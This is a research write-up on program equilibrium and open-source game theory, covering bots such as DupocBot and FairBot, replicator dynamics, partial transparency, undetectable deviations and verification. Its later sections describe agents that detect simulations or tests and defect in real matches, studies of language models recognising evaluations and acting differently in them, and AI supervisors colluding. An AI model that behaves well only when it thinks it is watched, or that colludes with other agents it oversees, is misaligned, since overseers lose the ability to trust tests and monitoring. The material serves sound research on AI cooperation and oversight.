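DBot, OBot and EBot come from the 2013 tournament. All four simulators run their counterpart against fixed test opponents, so their matches end without the random stop that the ε-grounded FairBot needs because it runs its counterpart on FairBot's own code. But a program may treat a test opponent differently from how it treats the simulator. For example, DBot cooperates with DefectBot because DefectBot passes DBot's test by defecting against itself.

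The table gives the row program's payoff against five of the eight programs, assuming a large proof budget that both provers share.

| | CooperateBot | TitForTatBot | OBot | EBot | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1* |
| **OBot** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
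| **EBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1* |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3* | 2 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The starred payoffs depend on the minimum length of a proof that a search fails, which is an open question. They would all be 2 if that proof fit within DupocBot's budget.

DupocBot cooperates with TitForTatBot but beats DBot and EBot. TitForTatBot cooperates because DupocBot's proof search succeeds against CooperateBot, and DupocBot can easily prove that it succeeds. DBot and EBot cooperate partly because DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot, so DupocBot has to prove that the search fails in order to prove that they will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that it can't do so within its budget, in which case it defects and earns 3 while the simulator loses 1.

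CupodBot scores 2 against both DBot and EBot. It cooperates by default, so it doesn't need to prove that they will cooperate. It also defects against DefectBot, as both bots' tests require.

OBot and DupocBot defect against each other regardless of proof length, because OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and DupocBot never does. Of the eight programs, OBot cooperates only with CooperateBot.

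The library doesn't include the ε-grounded FairBot, but its results can be worked out from the definitions. With a small ε, it and DBot would nearly always both cooperate, as would it and EBot, because running these programs is enough to determine their moves. Against OBot, both sides would nearly always defect. So a simulator can cooperate with some programs that DupocBot exploits, although DupocBot scores higher against them.

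### The 21 equilibria

In this setting, a player may also choose a program at random, with fixed probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria in which both players choose from the eight programs. There are infinitely many, but all of them are blends of 21 "extreme" equilibria, much as every point in a triangle is a blend of its three corners. They form three groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
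|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the fully cooperative group, each player uses one of four strategies:

- DupocBot every time
- CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3
- TitForTatBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3
- CooperateBot with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DupocBot with probability 1/9

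Any of the four can face any other, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 equilibria.

DupocBot is the only program that appears in all of them, because without it a player could gain by switching to DefectBot or OBot, which earn nothing against DupocBot. Suppose one player chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot otherwise. The table shows that the other player earns 2 by cooperating, 3c by switching to DefectBot and 2c + 3t by switching to OBot. For neither switch to earn more than 2, c can be at most 2/3 and 2c + 3t can be at most 2. Together, these conditions leave a probability of at least 1/9 for DupocBot.

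In the partly cooperative equilibrium, both players choose CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. In the fully defecting group, each player either always chooses DefectBot or chooses it two thirds of the time and OBot a third of the time. A larger share of OBot would make it worthwhile to switch to CooperateBot, which OBot rewards.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

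Equilibrium alone doesn't settle whether players end up cooperating, since mutual defection is still possible. Duclaux and colleagues therefore used replicator dynamics, a standard model of a large population in which programs meet at random and successful ones become more common:

> growth rate of a program's share = its average payoff − the population's average payoff

If all eight programs start with equal shares, DupocBot's average payoff is 1.875, TitForTatBot's is 1.625, OBot's is 1.375 and DBot's is 0, while the population average is about 1.03. DupocBot's share therefore grows fastest and DBot's shrinks fastest. The average payoffs change as the shares change, and the calculation continues until the shares settle.

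Duclaux and colleagues started from 1,000 random mixes of agents, and every one ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived in 955 of them, DupocBot and TitForTatBot in 30, DupocBot and CooperateBot in 7, and DupocBot alone in 8. DupocBot's final share was never below about 15%. The survivors all earn 2 from each other, so their shares stop changing.

No population settled in the partly cooperative equilibrium, where DupocBot earns the same 1.5 as the programs in use. If a few DupocBots enter, they also earn 2 from each other, so their share begins to grow.

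DupocBot's early success depends heavily on exploitation. In the even mix, three of its eight payoffs are the 3s it gets by defecting against DBot, EBot and CupodBot while they cooperate. The payoffs against DBot and EBot depend on the assumption about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, DupocBot can prove that both will cooperate, and its average in the even mix falls to 1.625, the same as TitForTatBot's. The population then reaches full cooperation from 95.9% of the starting mixes. The other 41 populations were still at full defection when the calculation ended. Two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, but no population settles in them.

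The model leaves out chance. In a finite population, CooperateBot's share could drift above 2/3, and DefectBot could then invade, as can happen in a population of FairBots.

### What changes with a different library

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other libraries, under their main assumption about proof length:

| Library | Starting mixes that reach full cooperation |
|---|---|
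| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten, with two "troll" programs | 97.5% |
| Twelve, with the trolls, CIMCIC and its mirror image, DIMDID | 100% |

Each troll defects against one prover, which it recognises by its exact code, and cooperates with everyone else. DupocTrollBot targets DupocBot but cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0. If DupocBot becomes rare among DefectBots and OBots, it scores points only against other DupocBots and recovers very slowly. In the ten-program library, 23 populations were still at full defection at the end.

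CIMCIC solves this problem. It acts as DupocBot does against all eight original programs, but its code is different, so DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. In the twelve-program library, CIMCIC survived alongside DupocBot in every population. Several cooperative programs with different code protect the population from an attack on any one of them.

Adding CIMCIC also gives the population another program that can sustain cooperation, which suggests that DupocBot's unique role comes partly from the choice of library. Adding the ε-grounded FairBot would have the same effect, because both players using it with a small ε would be a fully cooperative equilibrium without DupocBot.

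## What if an agent sees only part of its counterpart, or can tell that it is being simulated?

An agent without its counterpart's code may still know something about the counterpart, such as the similarity score in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. To model partial information more generally, Duclaux and colleagues represent each program's belief about its counterpart as a list of candidate programs with a probability for each. They want to know how much AI agents that supervise each other can learn about each other before the agents start to collude.

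### Acting on a belief

Each program in this model has a caution level between 0 and 1. The program works out what it would do against each candidate, then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least its caution level.

For example, take the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied at full transparency. Suppose a candidate's weight in the belief halves for each of the eight opponents against which it acts differently from the real counterpart. If the real counterpart is DupocBot, the belief looks like this:

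| Candidate | Probability | Would DupocBot cooperate with it? |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 50% | Yes |
| TitForTatBot | 12.5% | Yes |
| OBot | 12.5% | No |
| CupodBot | 12.5% | No |
| DefectBot | 6.3% | No |
| EBot | 3.1% | No |
| CooperateBot | 1.6% | Yes |
| DBot | 1.6% | No |

The candidates that DupocBot would cooperate with have a total probability of 64%. Two DupocBots with this view of each other therefore cooperate if their caution level is 0.6 and defect if it is 0.7.

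DupocBot can be exploited in this setting. When it can read its counterpart's code, any proof it finds is about the program it is facing. Here, its proofs are about candidate programs, so a correct proof may not describe its actual counterpart. Suppose it learns only that its counterpart comes from a company where 85% of the programs are DupocBots and 15% are DefectBots. At a caution level of 0.8, it cooperates with all of them and loses 1 to each DefectBot.

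Even a correct guess about the counterpart's identity doesn't restore the guarantee. DupocBot proves what a candidate would do if the candidate knew exactly whom it was facing, but the real counterpart also has only a belief about whom it is facing.

### Changes that the counterpart can't see

A DupocBot owner at that company could gain by switching to DefectBot. Outsiders would see no difference and keep cooperating, so the owner would earn 3 instead of 2.

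Duclaux and colleagues generalise this problem. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always get its program to take any action it likes by switching to another program that looks the same to the counterpart. If both players can do this, the only outcomes that remain in equilibrium are those of the original game without programs. The proof is short:

1. Suppose programs A and B are in equilibrium, and call B's action b.
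2. Let A's owner switch to a program A′ that looks the same as A to B, but takes the best action against b.
3. B receives the same belief as before, so it still takes action b.
4. Because A and B are in equilibrium, the switch can't have gained anything. A must already have been taking a best action against b.
5. The same argument applies to B's owner. Each action is a best reply to the other, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

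In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The theorem covers players who each pick one program, not those who choose among several at random.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in any equilibrium even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. By steps 1 to 4, that player defects. The other player would lose 1 by cooperating and can avoid the loss by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too.

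A signal can therefore reveal a lot about a program and still be useless for cooperation. Knowing who wrote the counterpart and in which language doesn't help if the same author could have written a defector in that language.

### How much has to be visible

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information their eight programs needed to cooperate. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that a signal removes. For example, narrowing eight equally likely programs to four gives a level of 1/3.

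They tested two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals give more weight to candidates that act like the real counterpart, and syntactic signals give more weight to candidates with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency level, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
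| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, they cycle among four programs without settling, and both sides cooperate about a fifth of the time.

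A caution level of 1 requires full transparency. With anything less, these beliefs never rule out any program completely, so there is always some chance that the counterpart is DefectBot.

The experiment covers only eight programs, all with the same caution level and the same kind of view of each other. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level. The thresholds rest on the assumption that proofs that a search failed don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, cooperation at the higher caution levels can appear at low transparency, disappear and then return, so there is no single threshold.

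The programs also make poor use of their information. Under both kinds of belief, the real counterpart is the most likely candidate at every transparency level above 0, so a program that treated the most likely candidate as certain would identify its counterpart every time. The thresholds therefore reflect the programs' cautious rule at least as much as the information they receive, and a program that used this information better might cooperate at much lower transparency levels.

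### Simulations that show only the odds

Simulation also gives only a partial view when it shows how likely a program is to cooperate but not whether it will. In the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues studied, such a simulation helps only if Alice can also choose to trust Bob's system only partially.

They also prove that this kind of simulation can't make both players better off in any game where the simulated system sees the simulator's choice before acting, assuming the system never picks a response when another would be better for both. Bob's system can treat Alice badly unless she makes the choice he prefers, and even then it can leave her with no more than she could have guaranteed herself, so she can't make up the payoff she gives up to simulate. Partial trust avoids this problem because the system can't tell how far Alice has trusted it.

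Simulation helps again in some games where the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice must choose the same one of two projects as Bob's system before the question of trust arises. If Bob picks at random between a system for one project and a system for the other, Alice always has a reason to simulate his system, since she needs to know which project to choose.

### Programs that recognise a simulation

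A simulated program can do even more damage if it can detect that it is being simulated. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of some Volkswagen diesel cars, which contained hidden software that detected emissions tests. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this is a case of undetectable deviation. If an agent sees only how its counterpart behaves in tests, and the counterpart can recognise tests, the counterpart's owner can change what it does in the real match without changing anything the agent sees.

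Suppose such a program meets an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05. The program runs no simulations of its own. It cooperates if it judges that it is in a simulation and defects if it judges that the match is real. If it is always right, it earns 3 and FairBot loses 1.

Now suppose the program is right only with probability a, both in simulations and in the real match. FairBot cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95a, and the program cooperates in the real match by mistake with probability 1 − a. On average, the program earns:

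> 3(0.05 + 0.95a) − (1 − a) = 3.85a − 0.85

| Chance of judging correctly | Program earns | FairBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.74 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 2.81 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |

The program could earn 2 by always cooperating, so trying to cheat pays once it judges correctly more than about 74% of the time.

The program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real match, so it can tell them apart only by using other information about its surroundings. A FairBot that searches for proofs isn't vulnerable to this, because it looks for a proof that the counterpart will cooperate in the real match, and no such proof exists for this program.

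Kovarik and colleagues argue that a simulation could in principle be indistinguishable from reality even to an advanced AI agent, because the agent perceives its surroundings only as a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same bits. They expect the practical difficulty to rise sharply with the amount of contact the agent needs with the outside world. For a given task, they suggest asking whether some agent is advanced enough to do it but simple enough to simulate convincingly. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* adds that the agent also has to forget whether anyone has tested it before.

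### Do language models recognise tests?

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked whether each was a test. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

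If the models' ratings follow bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond roughly to judging 69% and 81% of single transcripts correctly. The 74% at which an agent starts to gain by cheating against FairBot falls between them. But a simulated game may be easier or harder to recognise than a benchmark. The models were also answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues regard the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. The scores also depend on who produced the transcripts. Six of the models judged each other's real sessions, and all six found those of Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

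A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of the six models it studied to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were feigning good behaviour when tested. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's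 purpose raised or lowered its success substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

Newer models may be more inclined to change their behaviour when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which comes from a single task, very tentative.

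An internal Anthropic audit also found that in 43% of the transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) quotes the audit in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour, although that model mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessors did.

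These studies concern benchmarks and safety tests, so they don't show that a model would cooperate in a simulated game and defect in the real one. But they are a reason to trust a simulation of a recent language model less than a record of how it behaved when something was at stake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

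### Is the disclosed program the one that runs?

A proof about a program is no use if its owner runs a different one. A player who can show FairBot and secretly run DefectBot can change its action without changing the text its counterpart reads, so it has undetectable deviations. By the theorem, mutual defection is therefore the only outcome left in the Prisoner's Dilemma when disclosure is unverified, however carefully the counterpart reads the code.

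Kovarik and colleagues suggest treating a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings, which control how it picks words at random. Checking only the prompt would miss a change to any of the others. The check must also cover the action itself, because an owner who can override the program's decision afterwards doesn't need to tamper with the program.

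The simplest solution is again a trusted third party like Cecile, who runs the programs herself. Kovarik and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, that cryptography might one day replace her. The players would run a joint simulation, designed so that nobody learns anything if one of them departs from its share of the computation.

Existing technology offers partial substitutes. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, a method called remote attestation. The counterpart then has to trust the processor's maker instead of the program's owner. A cryptographic proof can also show that a particular program produced a particular output, but making one takes far more computation than running the program. The proof is available only once the output exists, which is too late in a one-shot game unless someone can cancel the action of a player whose proof fails.

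Even an imperfect check can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a player shows FairBot but runs DefectBot, and a check catches the switch with probability v before the counterpart acts. The player earns 3 if the check misses the switch and 0 if it's caught, for an average of 3(1 − v). Honest cooperation earns 2, so switching gives the player no advantage if v is at least 1/3. The counterpart still loses 1 whenever the check misses a switch, so only a perfect check would make the counterpart unexploitable again.
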